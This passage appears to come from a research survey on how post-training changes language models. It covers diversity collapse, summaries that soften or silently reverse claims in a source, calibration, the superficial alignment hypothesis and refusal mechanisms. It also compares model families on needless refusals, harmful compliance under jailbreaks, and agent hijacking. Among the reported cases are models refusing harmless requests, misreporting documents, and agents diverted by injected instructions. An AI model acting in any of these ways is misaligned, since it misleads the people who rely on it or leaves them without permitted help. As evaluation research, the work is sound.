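| Instruct (final) | 34 |
| RL-Zero, average | 93 |

Instruct SFT starts from Think SFT. Diversity falls from 100 in the base model to 38 after Think SFT, recovers to 62 when the model trains on direct answers, and drops to 39 at DPO. In this order, it makes more sense that Karouzos and colleagues describe the Think branch as collapsing at SFT and the Instruct branch at DPO. Measured from the base model, however, Instruct SFT has lost 38 points, more than the 23 that DPO then removes.

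The Vendi score gives a more intuitive sense of scale. It estimates the effective number of different answers, so 16 identical answers score 1 and 16 unrelated answers score 16. The average fell from about 3.4 for the base model to about 1.8 for the final Think and Instruct models, though the wording often became more varied. On story prompts, the final Think model scored much higher than the base model for variety of word sequences, but its stories were more similar in meaning, with diversity of meaning falling from 0.54 to 0.20.

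This matters for any method that relies on repeated attempts, such as majority voting, which samples several answers and keeps the most common one. Voting added 24 points to the base model's GSM8K accuracy but only 0.4 to the Think model's. Much of that difference arises because the Think model already scores 93%. MATH-Algebra allows a fairer comparison because the RL-Zero Math model and the Think model with its reasoning switched off both scored about 49% on it. Voting added 15 points for RL-Zero, whose correct answers were twice as diverse, and 7 for the Think model.

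### Why the training data may matter

Karouzos and colleagues attribute the steep fall at Think SFT to its training responses, which came from only two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. SFT trains the model to match those responses closely, so it reproduces their narrow range. The Instruct SFT data drew on more sources and left out the reasoning traces. DPO then had more variety to remove from the Instruct model than from the Think model, which had little left.

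The explanation is plausible, but the evidence is correlational. The two datasets also differ in their prompts and tasks, and no experiment varied only the number of source models. Retraining a model that has already lost much of its variety may also have its own effects.

The reasoning format is a less likely cause of the lost diversity. Switching off the Think models' reasoning traces left diversity almost unchanged on most tasks, although accuracy often fell sharply. The exception was summaries of a set of Reddit posts, where the final Think model's diversity rose from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. This contradicts Karouzos and colleagues' conclusion that switching off the traces never restores diversity. However, summary quality fell steeply, so some of the added diversity may come from bad summaries.

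Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026), in *I've Seen How This Goes*, found a similar decline in the older Olmo 2 7B, whose checkpoints run in a single line from base to SFT, DPO and RLVR. They registered their predictions in advance and used a different measure. A separate base model, Qwen2.5-3B, reads ten responses to a prompt one after another. If the responses are repetitive, the earlier ones make the last one easy to predict. The score is

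$$D_{Ca_n}=C\times a_n$$

where $a_n$ is the number of bits per byte needed to predict the last response after reading the others, averaged over different orders. $C$ is a coherence factor that stops random text from counting as diverse. It equals $2^{-h}$, where $h$ is the average number of bits per byte when Qwen reads each response alone. If $h$ is 1.2 and $a_n$ is 0.7, then $C$ is 0.44 and the score is about 0.30.

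On 150 AlpacaEval prompts, the mean score fell from 0.481 for the base model to 0.329 after SFT, 0.286 after DPO and 0.281 after RLVR. SFT accounted for about three quarters of the total decline. The order was the same on 39 prompts from NoveltyBench, a test of varied output. Khoriaty and colleagues report all three predicted declines as significant, but they list a p-value of 1.0 for the step from SFT to DPO on AlpacaEval. That looks like an error, given the size of the difference and the clearly significant result for the same step on NoveltyBench. They also dropped 111 of their 300 prompts because some responses were too short to compare. The study supports the general decline but does not test the explanation based on SFT data.

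### Summaries that change the source

A summary should report what a document claims, even when the claim is false. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested whether aligned models do this. They wrote 940 pairs of documents on subjects such as health, social bias, mathematics and politics. Both documents in a pair use the same template, which presents a claim as the conclusion of a large study. The claim in one document agrees with what models usually learn, and the claim in the other conflicts with it.

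A judge model counted a summary as faithful if it reported the claim unchanged, with or without a clearly separate disclaimer. The main measure is

$$\text{FaithGap}=\text{faithful rate}_{\text{agreeing}}-\text{faithful rate}_{\text{conflicting}}$$

Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, for example, faithfully summarised 95.7% of agreeing documents but 69.6% of conflicting ones. The template was the same for both, so general weakness at summarising cannot explain the difference.

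| Model | FaithGap (points) |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 7.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 26.1 |
| Tulu 3 8B: SFT / DPO / final | 6.3 / 26.1 / 23.2 |
| Tulu 3 70B: SFT / DPO / final | 4.2 / 31.2 / 31.4 |
| Olmo 3 7B: SFT / DPO | 5.0 / 11.3 |
| Olmo 3 32B: DPO | 24.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.3 |

All 22 checkpoints had a positive gap, and larger models in the same family generally had larger ones. The gap also depends on the training recipe. Tulu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct start from the same base model, but Tulu's gap is three times as large.

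Models also fail in different ways. On safety-related documents with conflicting claims, Tulu 3 70B reversed the claim without warning in 46.9% of its summaries after DPO, up from 6.2% after SFT. Claude Sonnet mostly refused, which counts as unfaithful by this measure, but readers can see a refusal. Asking models to reason first often made the results worse, and it widened Llama 3.1 70B's gap to 40.7 points.

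Silent reversal seems to depend on the formal style of the test documents. When Zahraei and colleagues gave seven models 328 real posts containing health misinformation, between 37% and 46% of the direct summaries were unfaithful. Most of these unfaithful summaries softened the claim. Only two of 4,592 responses, including those with reasoning, silently reversed it.

The evidence on the base model is thinner. Zahraei and colleagues measured how strongly the Olmo 3 7B checkpoints favoured faithful over unfaithful summaries written by the final model, but did not have the base model write its own. On safety-related documents, the base model favoured the faithful summaries more often than the final model did, and this preference dipped most at DPO. This suggests that post-training is a cause, but it does not show how often a base model would misreport a document in practice.

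Safety data explains only part of the effect. When Zahraei and colleagues trained their own Llama-based models without it, faithfulness on safety-related documents rose by 7.5 points after DPO, but the gap across all documents fell only from 21.8 to 20.2 points. The remaining gap may exist because models also correct claims that contradict facts they have learned.

### Does confidence still match accuracy?

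A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that answers given with 70% confidence are correct 70% of the time. Confidence can be stated in words or implied by the probability the model gives to an answer. Pretraining and reinforcement learning affect implied confidence differently.

Suppose a model cannot tell a certain group of questions apart, and the answer is A for 70% of them and B for the rest. The next-token loss is lowest when the model gives A a probability of 0.7. Under RLVR, a model that answers A with probability $q$ earns an average reward of

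$$0.7q+0.3(1-q)=0.3+0.4q$$

which is highest at $q=1$. A calibrated model with $q=0.7$ earns 0.58, while one that always answers A earns 0.70. The reward therefore pushes the implied confidence towards 100%, although the model is still right only 70% of the time. It could still state the correct confidence in words if it had learned to do so.

In *Epidemiology of Large Language Models*, Plečko, Okanović and colleagues (2025) tested a related ability: whether models' probabilities match US population statistics. For example, they asked models whether a person aged 16 has ever used marijuana and compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no" with survey data. Instruction tuning improved some models and made others worse.

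All the models did poorly. On the simpler tasks, the best average score was 22 out of 100 when Plečko and colleagues inferred probabilities from the models' answers. A score of 0 means no better than treating every answer as equally likely. The best score rose to 41 when they asked for the probability directly. These results do not settle whether post-training harms calibration, because they measure how well models estimate how common something is, not how well they estimate whether their own answers are right.

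Agreement between repeated answers is another sign of confidence, but it can mislead. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, Karouzos and colleagues found that majority voting lowered accuracy for every model because the most common answer was often the misconception. Post-training increases agreement, which makes such errors look more certain.

### Which losses come with the gains?

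Some of the variety is lost because the model gives fewer wrong answers. Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity again using only correct answers. On HumanEval, a coding test, less than 10% of the fall in diversity remained, so nearly all of it came from greater accuracy. On MBPP, another coding test, 38% remained, and in mathematics between 57% and 64% did. On IFEval, 83% remained, which means the model had stopped producing many answers that would have met the test's constraints.

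Stories have no correct answer to filter by. A judge preferred the final Think and Instruct models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. The RL-Zero models kept almost all of the base model's diversity but wrote no better than it did. It might be possible to improve stories without losing so much diversity, but none of these checkpoints did so. Broader SFT data alone may not be enough, since the Instruct branch had more varied data and still finished with about a third of the base model's diversity.

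The few-shot losses look easier to avoid, because the newer Llama models don't have them and blended models often outperform both parents. Misreporting also looks partly avoidable. Removing safety data would be a poor solution, because it cut the score on safety tests from 80.1 to 48.4 after DPO and improved overall faithfulness only slightly. Zahraei and colleagues had much more success by rebuilding the DPO pairs so that faithful summaries of conflicting documents were the chosen responses, which reduced the gap from 21.6 to 10.7 points. A model can report a false claim accurately and add a separate warning, so safety does not require it to change what the source says.

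## How much of the assistant is already in the base model?

Post-training uses a tiny fraction of the text that pretraining does, yet it turns a text predictor into an assistant. One explanation, which *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) calls the superficial alignment hypothesis, is that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and alignment only teaches it which format to use when it talks to people. The hypothesis has held up well for conversational style, less well for reasoning, and only in part for refusals.

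### A thousand examples

Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA base model on 1,000 prompts with responses, about 750,000 tokens, without preference tuning or reinforcement learning. Most of the examples came from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit, and the researchers wrote 200 themselves. On 300 new prompts, crowd workers rated the model's answers as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases. Against DaVinci003, an earlier OpenAI model trained on human feedback, the figure was 65%.

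The training was less effective at teaching refusals. Thirteen of the examples declined a harmful request at least in part. The tuned model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only six of the ten with malicious intent. Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, later applied the same recipe to Llama 2 7B. Its harmfulness score on AdvBench rose from 3.84 to 4.63, because the thousand examples had taught it to answer requests, including harmful ones. Meta's own chat version scored 1.00.

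### Counting the tokens that change

If alignment is mostly a matter of format, a base model and its aligned version should agree on most of the words in an answer. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) checked this token by token in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*. The aligned model answers a question, always choosing its most probable token. At each position in that answer, the base model takes the question and the answer so far and ranks every possible next token. The rank it gives to the aligned model's choice is the base rank, $\eta$. A position is unshifted if $\eta=1$, marginal if $\eta$ is 2 or 3, and shifted if $\eta$ is higher.

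Take the question "What is the capital of Australia?" and these made-up ranks:

| Aligned model's token | Great | question | ! | The | capital | of | Australia | is | Canberra | . |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rank | 60 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Eight of the ten positions are unshifted, one is marginal, and only "Great" is shifted. The base model would not have opened with a compliment, but it would have named the same city.

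Lin and colleagues compared Llama 2 7B with its chat version on 1,000 questions. The chat model's token was the base model's top choice at 77.7% of positions and among its top three at 92.2%. The tokens outside the top three were mostly stylistic, such as "Thank" and "However", or belonged to refusals and warnings, such as "sorry" and "cannot". These shifts were most common early in the response, which may help explain why further tuning weakens alignment.

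These figures make the two models look more alike than they are, because the base model is given the aligned model's text at every step. Each disagreement therefore lasts only one token, whereas a base model generating on its own would continue from the token it chose. If the models agreed independently at each position with a probability of 0.777, they would write the same 20 tokens only 0.6% of the time. The change from base to aligned model may also be complicated even if it affects few tokens. *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (Hewitt, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a weak chess engine that picks the same move as a strong one 95% of the time. Knowing which moves to change, and how, could still be very complicated.

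*Sparse but Critical* (2026) compared models before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Token probabilities barely moved at most positions, often more than 80% of them and sometimes more than 98%, yet performance changed significantly. SFT shifted far more positions. The number of changed tokens is therefore a poor guide to how much a model has gained.

### An assistant from a prompt

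A more direct test supplies the format without changing the weights. Lin and colleagues did this with a method they called URIAL, which puts a system prompt and three sample exchanges, 1,011 tokens in total, before every question to a base model. In one sample, the user asks for the best way to torture a friend who stole money, and the reply raises the ethical problem and suggests something constructive. OpenAI models graded the answers from 1 to 5 on six qualities, including helpfulness, clarity and safety.

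| Model and prompt | Average | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B base, simple template | 2.90 | 1.57 |
| Llama 2 7B base, URIAL | 4.33 | 4.29 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 4.47 | 5.00 |
| Mistral 7B base, URIAL | 4.63 | 4.92 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 4.44 | 4.75 |

The prompt closed most of the gap between Llama and its chat version, and with it Mistral scored higher than its instruct version. But several of the six qualities measure the kind of polish that the samples demonstrate. Chen and colleagues found that URIAL raised Llama 2 7B's accuracy on school maths problems only from 3.7% to 4.9%, while the chat model reached 23.0%. Lin and colleagues themselves say that coding and mathematics may still need tuning.

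### Learning to answer without seeing the questions

Hewitt and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on the LIMA responses without the instructions, a method they call response tuning. In comparisons scored by a judge model, the response-tuned model won 43.3% of the time against a normally instruction-tuned model, where 50% would mean equal quality. The untuned base model won 2.4% of the time against the same instruction-tuned model.

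This seems to be because the base model already matches responses to instructions. Given an instruction, it assigned a higher probability to the right response than to one written for a different instruction 80.4% of the time, compared with 77.4% after instruction tuning. Other continuations, such as more questions, are likelier still, so the base model doesn't normally produce the right response. For example, it might give a requested tiramisu recipe a probability of one in a billion and an unrelated biography one in a trillion. If training on responses alone made both a million times likelier, the recipe would still be a thousand times likelier than the biography.

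Training on one narrow task also worked, even when the task's responses looked nothing like a good general answer. Against the same instruction-tuned model, Llama 2 7B won 23.7% of comparisons after training only on maths problems, 22.9% after poems, 16.9% after short Python programs and 14.6% after recipes. The maths-trained model answered ordinary questions in prose, though it often ended with the "####" and a number that close every solution in the maths dataset. Only the chess-trained model did no better than the base model, winning 2.1% of comparisons and replying to almost everything with a chess game.

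Hewitt and colleagues even got a win rate of 24.4% without any training, by adjusting the base model's token probabilities with three handwritten rules. The rules made responses more likely to end as they got longer, penalised repeated words, and raised or lowered 15 tokens by fixed amounts. They lowered several tokens, including "I", "We" and "Should", because the base model tended to use these words to refuse for no good reason.

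Instruction data in the pretraining set could explain some of this, but an early OLMo model, whose developers had not deliberately included any, had a 43.7% win rate after response tuning, almost the same as Llama's. Tuning a base model on a single domain may unintentionally produce a general assistant, and Hewitt and colleagues recommend testing it for safety as one. These experiments give no evidence that such a model also learns to refuse.

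### Safety from the output layer, arithmetic from elsewhere

Chen and colleagues tried to measure the superficial part of alignment by limiting where a change could happen. A language model's layers turn the text so far into a vector, and a final output layer turns that vector into a score for each possible next token. They froze everything except the output layer of a base model and trained a correction to it:

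$$\hat{l} = (W_b+\Delta W_b)\,f_b(x)$$

Here $f_b(x)$ is the vector that the base model computes from text $x$, $W_b$ is its output layer, $\Delta W_b$ is the correction and $\hat{l}$ is the list of token scores. Training pushed the resulting probabilities towards those of the aligned model. The correction can change which tokens the model prefers, but not how earlier layers process the text.

| Test | 7B: base | 7B: corrected | 7B: chat | 13B: base | 13B: corrected | 13B: chat |
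|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths, % correct | 3.7 | 14.0 | 23.0 | 6.6 | 22.6 | 32.4 |
| TruthfulQA, % true and informative | 34 | 66 | 68 | 23 | 55 | 71 |
| AdvBench, harmfulness score | 3.84 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4.34 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Across the two Llama 2 models, the correction recovered the whole safety gain, 78% of the gain in truthfulness and 58% of the gain in maths. The shortfall in maths shows in a problem asking for the total cost of three batches of pastries. The corrected model set out its steps as neatly as the chat model and got all three subtotals right, but it added $204, $160 and $330 to make $894. The chat model gave the correct total, $694.

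The safety result is striking but limited, because AdvBench consists of openly harmful requests, which a model can recognise from the wording. A low harmfulness score on them is weak evidence of how the corrected model would handle disguised requests, or of how many harmless ones it would decline.

### Measuring what a task still needs

The word "superficial" had meant few examples in one experiment, a short prompt in another and a change to the last layer in a third. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replaced these with one quantity, the length of the shortest program that makes a model good enough at a task:

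$$C(T_\delta\mid\theta)=\min_{P}\{\text{len}(P):\text{score}_T(P_\theta)\ge\delta\}$$

$T$ is the task, $\delta$ is the required score, and $P_\theta$ is a program that can use the model's weights $\theta$, which don't count toward its length. The program might contain a prompt, some compressed training examples or the weights of a LoRA adapter, and whatever it contains counts toward its length in bits. The hypothesis is then that many tasks that would otherwise need a very long program need only a short one once a pretrained model is available. No one can compute the true minimum length, so the shortest program found gives an upper bound on it.

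Some of these programs are tiny compared with the terabytes of data used in pretraining. The pretrained models scored below 30% on GSM8K. With a 4,358-bit program (about 545 bytes), Olmo 3 32B reached 72.2%. A 151-kilobyte program raised that to 78.4%, and longer programs barely helped.

Post-training greatly shortened the programs needed to reach high scores. The pretrained Olmo 3 7B needed a program of about 5 million bits for its best GSM8K score and 25 million for its best IFEval score. After post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits made little difference. Post-training also raised the best scores. SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model from Hugging Face, went from 58.4% to 82.8% on GSM8K. That increase could be new capability, or the search may have missed better programs for the pretrained model. The post-training data also included the training sets for both benchmarks.

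Vergara-Browne and colleagues use this definition to answer some critics of the hypothesis. Earlier studies objected that performance keeps improving well beyond a few examples, and they reply that a higher required score may need more information. They also see no reason why knowledge must be readable by the output layer alone to count as present, and on GSM8K the output-layer method gave neither short programs nor high scores. But they set no threshold for how short a program must be, so a reader who wants a yes-or-no answer must choose a point on the curve relating program length to score.

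### Same knowledge, different use

The models' internals show a similar split between what stays and what changes. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li et al., 2025) located where Llama 3.1 8B stores facts by copying internal activations from a true statement into a matching false one and checking where this changed the model's true-or-false judgment. The resulting maps were almost identical before and after post-training, with correlations of at least 0.98 across seven datasets.

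Du and colleagues also compared how the models represent truth. They subtracted each model's average activation on false statements from its average on true ones to get a "truth direction". A classifier built on the base model's direction worked about as well on the instruct model as one built on the instruct model's own, with differences of less than 4 percentage points. But post-training did add something, since activations copied from the base model usually worked in the post-trained model, while copies in the other direction often failed.

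A model can represent a fact without using it in its answers. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked six base models and their post-trained versions whether a German text came from a human or an AI. Simple classifiers applied to the models' activations separated the two kinds of text well, but the models' own answers did not, and post-training made the answers worse on average. Post-training did help with negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China". Every model's activations distinguished true statements from false ones almost perfectly, but several base models answered badly until they were post-trained. The survey study of withheld cultural knowledge found a similar gap between what models represent and what they answer.

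Laubrock then joined the lower layers of one checkpoint to the upper layers of another to find where the change in the authorship answers came from. In the two models with a checkpoint for each stage, the change arose during SFT and depended on weights in the early layers, which goes against the idea that alignment only adjusts the last step of the computation. Adding only about 2,000 correctly labelled judgments of news texts to 20,000 ordinary training conversations taught the tuned model to use its existing representation in a way that improved its answers on newspaper and textbook passages but reversed them on chat messages.

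### Base models that refuse

Base models already refuse some harmful requests, so post-training does not have to build refusal from nothing. In a 2024 experiment with 100 harmful requests, the base versions of Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B refused 48% on average, compared with 90% for their chat versions. The prompts took the form of a dialogue between a user and an assistant, and keyword matching identified the refusals.

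The same experiment compared the models' refusal directions. A refusal direction is the average activation on harmful requests minus the average on harmless ones, and adding it to a model's activations makes the model refuse more. In Gemma 2 and Qwen 1.5, the direction taken from the chat model also controlled refusals in the base model. This suggests that chat training strengthened an existing mechanism.

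Critics replied that recent base models are trained on more than ordinary web text. Qwen 2's developers mixed instruction data and text generated by earlier Qwen models into pretraining, and Qwen 1.5 may have had similar data. Web pages collected after ChatGPT's release also contain its refusals. LLaMA 1 is a useful check because its training data predates ChatGPT. Its base model still refused about half the requests, but the refusals were short and blunt, and some were merely claims not to understand. Its chat version gave long moral explanations, and refusal directions transferred less well between the base and chat models.

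Chatbot transcripts are therefore not necessary for refusals, though they may explain why newer base models' refusals sound so much like an assistant's. How often a base model refuses also depends heavily on the prompt. Pythia 12B, an older model with public training data, refused 13% of harmful requests in a bare user-and-assistant format. When the prompt began with a description of a helpful and polite assistant, it refused all of them, often by claiming to be incapable of the task. A text predictor can write a refusal without having a general policy against harm, because a refusal is a plausible continuation of such a dialogue.

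Later work has found weaker links between base and instruct refusals. The Llama 3.1 8B base model refused 21% of harmful requests in the tests by Du and colleagues, and its refusal direction had little similarity to the instruct model's. They added directions from different checkpoints to see which would make a model refuse harmless requests:

| Direction added | SFT model refuses (%) | Instruct model refuses (%) |
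|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 |
| From the base model | 85 | 8 |
| From the SFT model | 100 | 98 |
| From the instruct model | not tested | 100 |

Du and colleagues conclude that the base direction transfers poorly. This is true for the instruct model, but the 85% for the SFT model suggests that it has something in common with the base model. The SFT model is Tulu 3, which the Allen Institute for AI trained from the same base, while the instruct model is Meta's. The difference between the columns may therefore reflect different training recipes as much as different training stages.

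In the Olmo family, most of the refusal mechanism appears at SFT. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) reports little refusal in an OLMo base model. By the SFT checkpoint, the model has a working refusal direction that stays closely aligned with the final model's. For Olmo 3 7B, *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) measured a cosine of 0.155 between the base and instruct models' refusal directions (1 would mean the same direction), while 95% of matched random comparisons fell below 0.070. The base model thus has a weak precursor of the instruct model's refusal mechanism, and the last phase of base training brought it no closer to that mechanism.

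Reblitz-Richardson contrasts this with the model's representation of moral content, which reached a cosine of 0.999 with its final pretraining state. A comparison across post-training is fairer, and there the moral representation kept a cosine of 0.757, still far above 0.155. Olmo 3 had learned to distinguish moral from neutral content before post-training began, and post-training built most of the link from harmful requests to refusals.

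### What is new in a chat model

The comparisons so far test for properties chosen in advance. A crosscoder is a small network that searches more broadly by learning a shared dictionary of concepts from the activations of two models. Each concept, or latent, has one vector for the base model and one for the chat model. The crosscoder approximates each model's activations by adding up that model's vectors for the active latents. If a latent's base vector has zero length, the concept appears to exist only in the chat model.

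*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) showed that this test had inflated earlier counts of new concepts. The original training loss penalizes the length of every vector, so it can shrink a short one to zero. Suppose a concept has strength 1 in the chat model and 0.2 in the base model, and the loss is the squared error plus 0.5 times each vector's length. Keeping the full base vector adds $0.5\times0.2=0.1$ to the loss, while deleting it adds only $0.2^2=0.04$. The chat vector shrinks only to 0.75, so the concept looks exclusive to the chat model even though the base model has it too. A concept can also look new when the crosscoder represents it in the base model with a different combination of latents.

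Minder and colleagues compared Gemma 2 2B with its chat version and found that most of the 3,176 latents that appeared to be chat-only were artefacts of this kind. They then used a different loss, which keeps only the most active latents and does not penalise length. Most of the remaining chat-only latents were real and easy to interpret. Several responded to different reasons for refusing, such as dangerous instructions or ethnic stereotypes. Others responded when a user stated something false, asked about the model's own feelings or requested an answer of a certain length.

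About 40% of these latents were active mainly on the chat template's markers. Replacing the base model's activations with the chat model's at those markers alone recovered much of the chat model's behaviour. This fits the idea that post-training teaches a model to recognise its role, but the markers did not account for the whole difference between the models. The whole dictionary closed 78% of the gap in token probabilities near the start of a response and 59% over full responses.

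The results come from the middle layer of one small model. A crosscoder also cannot distinguish a concept that chat training created from an old one that now responds to different text, so even the corrected count may overstate how many concepts are new.

### What "base" means now

All these comparisons assume that the base model reflects pretraining alone, which is less and less true. Olmo 3's midtraining data includes instruction data, and other recent base models that answer questions well may also have been trained to do so.

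Some base models have also been trained on benchmark questions. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) gave four public base models a few solved examples and a test question, then let them keep generating text after the answer. Some reproduced other questions and answers from the same test that were not in the prompt. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of the HumanEval coding problems with their reference solutions, including a misspelling of "example", and 80% of GSM8K. The paper then recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks with every leaked item marked wrong.

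| Base model | HumanEval leaked (%) | Reported average | Average with leaked items marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1 | 77.95 | 76.48 |
| Hy3-preview | 6.7 | 79.86 | 78.55 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8 | 80.01 | 75.03 |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3 | 85.17 | 68.55 |

ERNIE falls from first place to last. The corrected averages may understate a model's ability, since it might have solved some leaked problems without having seen them. The test can also miss leaks, because it counts only word-for-word copies and a model may have trained on a question without reproducing it exactly.

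Leaks of this kind would undermine tests of the superficial alignment hypothesis. If a short prompt raises a base model's GSM8K score, and the model has memorised GSM8K, the prompt may have elicited stored answers rather than an ability to reason. "Base" now describes a checkpoint's place in the training sequence, whatever data it was trained on. Earlier checkpoints, where developers release them, allow a cleaner comparison. Vergara-Browne and colleagues ran most of their experiments on Olmo 3 and SmolLM3 checkpoints from the end of the first pretraining stage, before midtraining added instruction data.

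## How do open-weight model families differ in their alignment?

Model families differ widely in how often they help with harmful requests and how often they decline harmless ones. The early Llama models decline too many harmless requests, while Mistral 7B and the DeepSeek-R1 distillations help with too many harmful ones. The distillations are smaller Qwen and Llama models that DeepSeek trained to imitate the reasoning of its R1 model. Some Qwen models do well on both measures. Most of the difference probably comes from post-training, but the rankings also depend on how researchers test, so the same model can look cautious in one study and careless in another.

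### Harmful answers and needless refusals

*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) measured both kinds of error in 21 open-weight instruct models. The table shows some of its results on OR-Bench, a set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, and on a separate set of harmful requests. Llama 3.3 70B judged the responses, including its own.

| Model | Harmless requests refused (%) | Harmful requests helped with (%) |
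|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 10.38 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3 8B | 11.12 | 0.30 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.67 | 0.46 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.26 | 4.36 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 7.88 | 0.00 |
| Qwen 1.5 7B | 0.85 | 4.30 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.04 | 13.79 |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B (distilled) | 0.26 | 29.71 |
| Airavata 7B | 40.70 | 11.70 |

Llama 3 8B rarely gave harmful help but refused one in nine harmless requests. DeepSeek-R1 7B almost never refused a harmless request but helped with nearly 30% of the harmful ones. Qwen 2.5 7B had low rates of both errors, so a model can avoid harmful answers without refusing much else. Airavata, an Indian model, had high rates of both errors.

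Across all the models, the correlation between the rate of refusing harmless requests and the rate of complying with harmful ones was −0.032. Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that a model's refusal rate is almost useless for predicting its harmful compliance. This is too strong, because Airavata refused far more harmless requests than any other model and pulls the correlation towards zero. Without it, the correlation in their results is about −0.38. Models that over-refuse may therefore give somewhat less harmful help, although with so few models this could be chance. Even a correlation of −0.38 would account for only about 14% of the variation in harmful compliance.

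Between Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.3 70B, over-refusal fell from 11.12% to 0.26% and harmful compliance rose from 0.30% to 4.36%. These figures, reported by Al Hasan and Biswas, suggest that alignment behavior can vary within a family, although they argue that it stays consistent across generations and sizes. Their statistical test of family differences covered only a few generations of Llama and Qwen and found no significant difference, so anyone choosing a model needs results for the exact checkpoint.

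Averages can also hide which harmless requests a model refuses. On ToxiGen, a dataset of statements about demographic groups, Llama 3.1 8B refused 16.3% of the harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people, about twice its overall rate of 8.6%. When a user wrote that they were proud to be Jewish, Llama 3 8B declined to reply on the grounds that its response might seem discriminatory.

### Which models withstand attack?

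OR-Bench's harmful requests are mostly direct, but *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (Li, Zhen and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models withstand attempts to get past their refusals. It compared 32 open-weight models from 13 families, with 3 to 235 billion parameters, on about 22,000 prompts from five safety datasets. Two of the datasets include known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to defeat refusals. The researchers ran each dataset unmodified and then under four additional attack settings. Qwen3Guard, a safety classifier from Alibaba, judged each response nine times, and the majority verdict counted. A response counted as unsafe if either the answer or the reasoning trace, where there was one, contained harmful material.

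Each model's score is

$$R=\frac{1}{5}\sum_{d=1}^{5}\max_{a}\,\text{ASR}_{d,a}$$

where $\text{ASR}_{d,a}$ is the attack success rate on dataset $d$ under setting $a$. A model that gives unsafe responses to 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 60% of a dataset's prompts under five settings therefore scores 60% for that dataset.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b was the safest individual model, followed by Alibaba's Qwen3-Next 80B Thinking and gpt-oss-120b. The safest families were gpt-oss, Qwen3-Next and Google's Gemma 3, and the least safe were Seed-OSS, the DeepSeek-R1 distillations and Mistral v0.3.

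Scoring by the worst setting strongly affects this order. Seed-OSS 36B ranks near the bottom because its attack success rate reached 96.5% under the strongest attack, even though it was only 0.6% in one test with plainly worded requests and no attack. Li and colleagues also tested models with a thinking switch in both modes, which gave those models roughly twice as many chances to fail. The gpt-oss models did best despite the extra testing, but it may have lowered Seed-OSS's rank. The ranking also leaves out over-refusal.

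Neither model size nor release date predicted safety well. Larger Gemma models were safer than smaller ones, but in the gpt-oss, Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek-R1 distilled families, larger models tended to be less safe. Seed-OSS 36B and GLM-4.5-Air, both from the summer of 2025, were less safe than Llama 3.1 8B from July 2024. Some developers have improved, though. Mistral's Ministral 3 14B, from December 2025, was much safer than its 7B model from 2023.

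### US government tests of Chinese models

In 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), compared three open-weight models from the Chinese company DeepSeek (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (NIST, 2025) reports that R1-0528, the most secure DeepSeek model tested, still responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests when CAISI used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the US models. Agents running R1-0528 were also, on average, 12 times as likely as agents running US frontier models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task.

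CAISI did this work under a presidential plan for evaluating Chinese AI, and NIST presented the results in its announcement as evidence that "American AI dominates". That framing cannot explain a gap as large as the one between 94% and 8%. But the US figure is an average over four models, three of them closed, so it does not show how the open-weight gpt-oss did by itself.

GLM-5.2, the next model CAISI tested for safeguards, did better. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) compared the Chinese company's open-weight model with DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2.6 and recent closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Evaluators ran GLM-5.2 on their own servers. The tests included 30 clearly malicious requests for help with cyberattacks and a private set of sensitive biology questions.

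GLM-5.2 refused most of the cyberattack requests, even when CAISI used whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best against it. But it never refused in ten longer tasks that involved developing software exploits with no stated malicious purpose, which suggests that its refusals depend heavily on the wording of the request. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models did, but much more often than the US models. None of 31 public attacks for hijacking agents succeeded against it.

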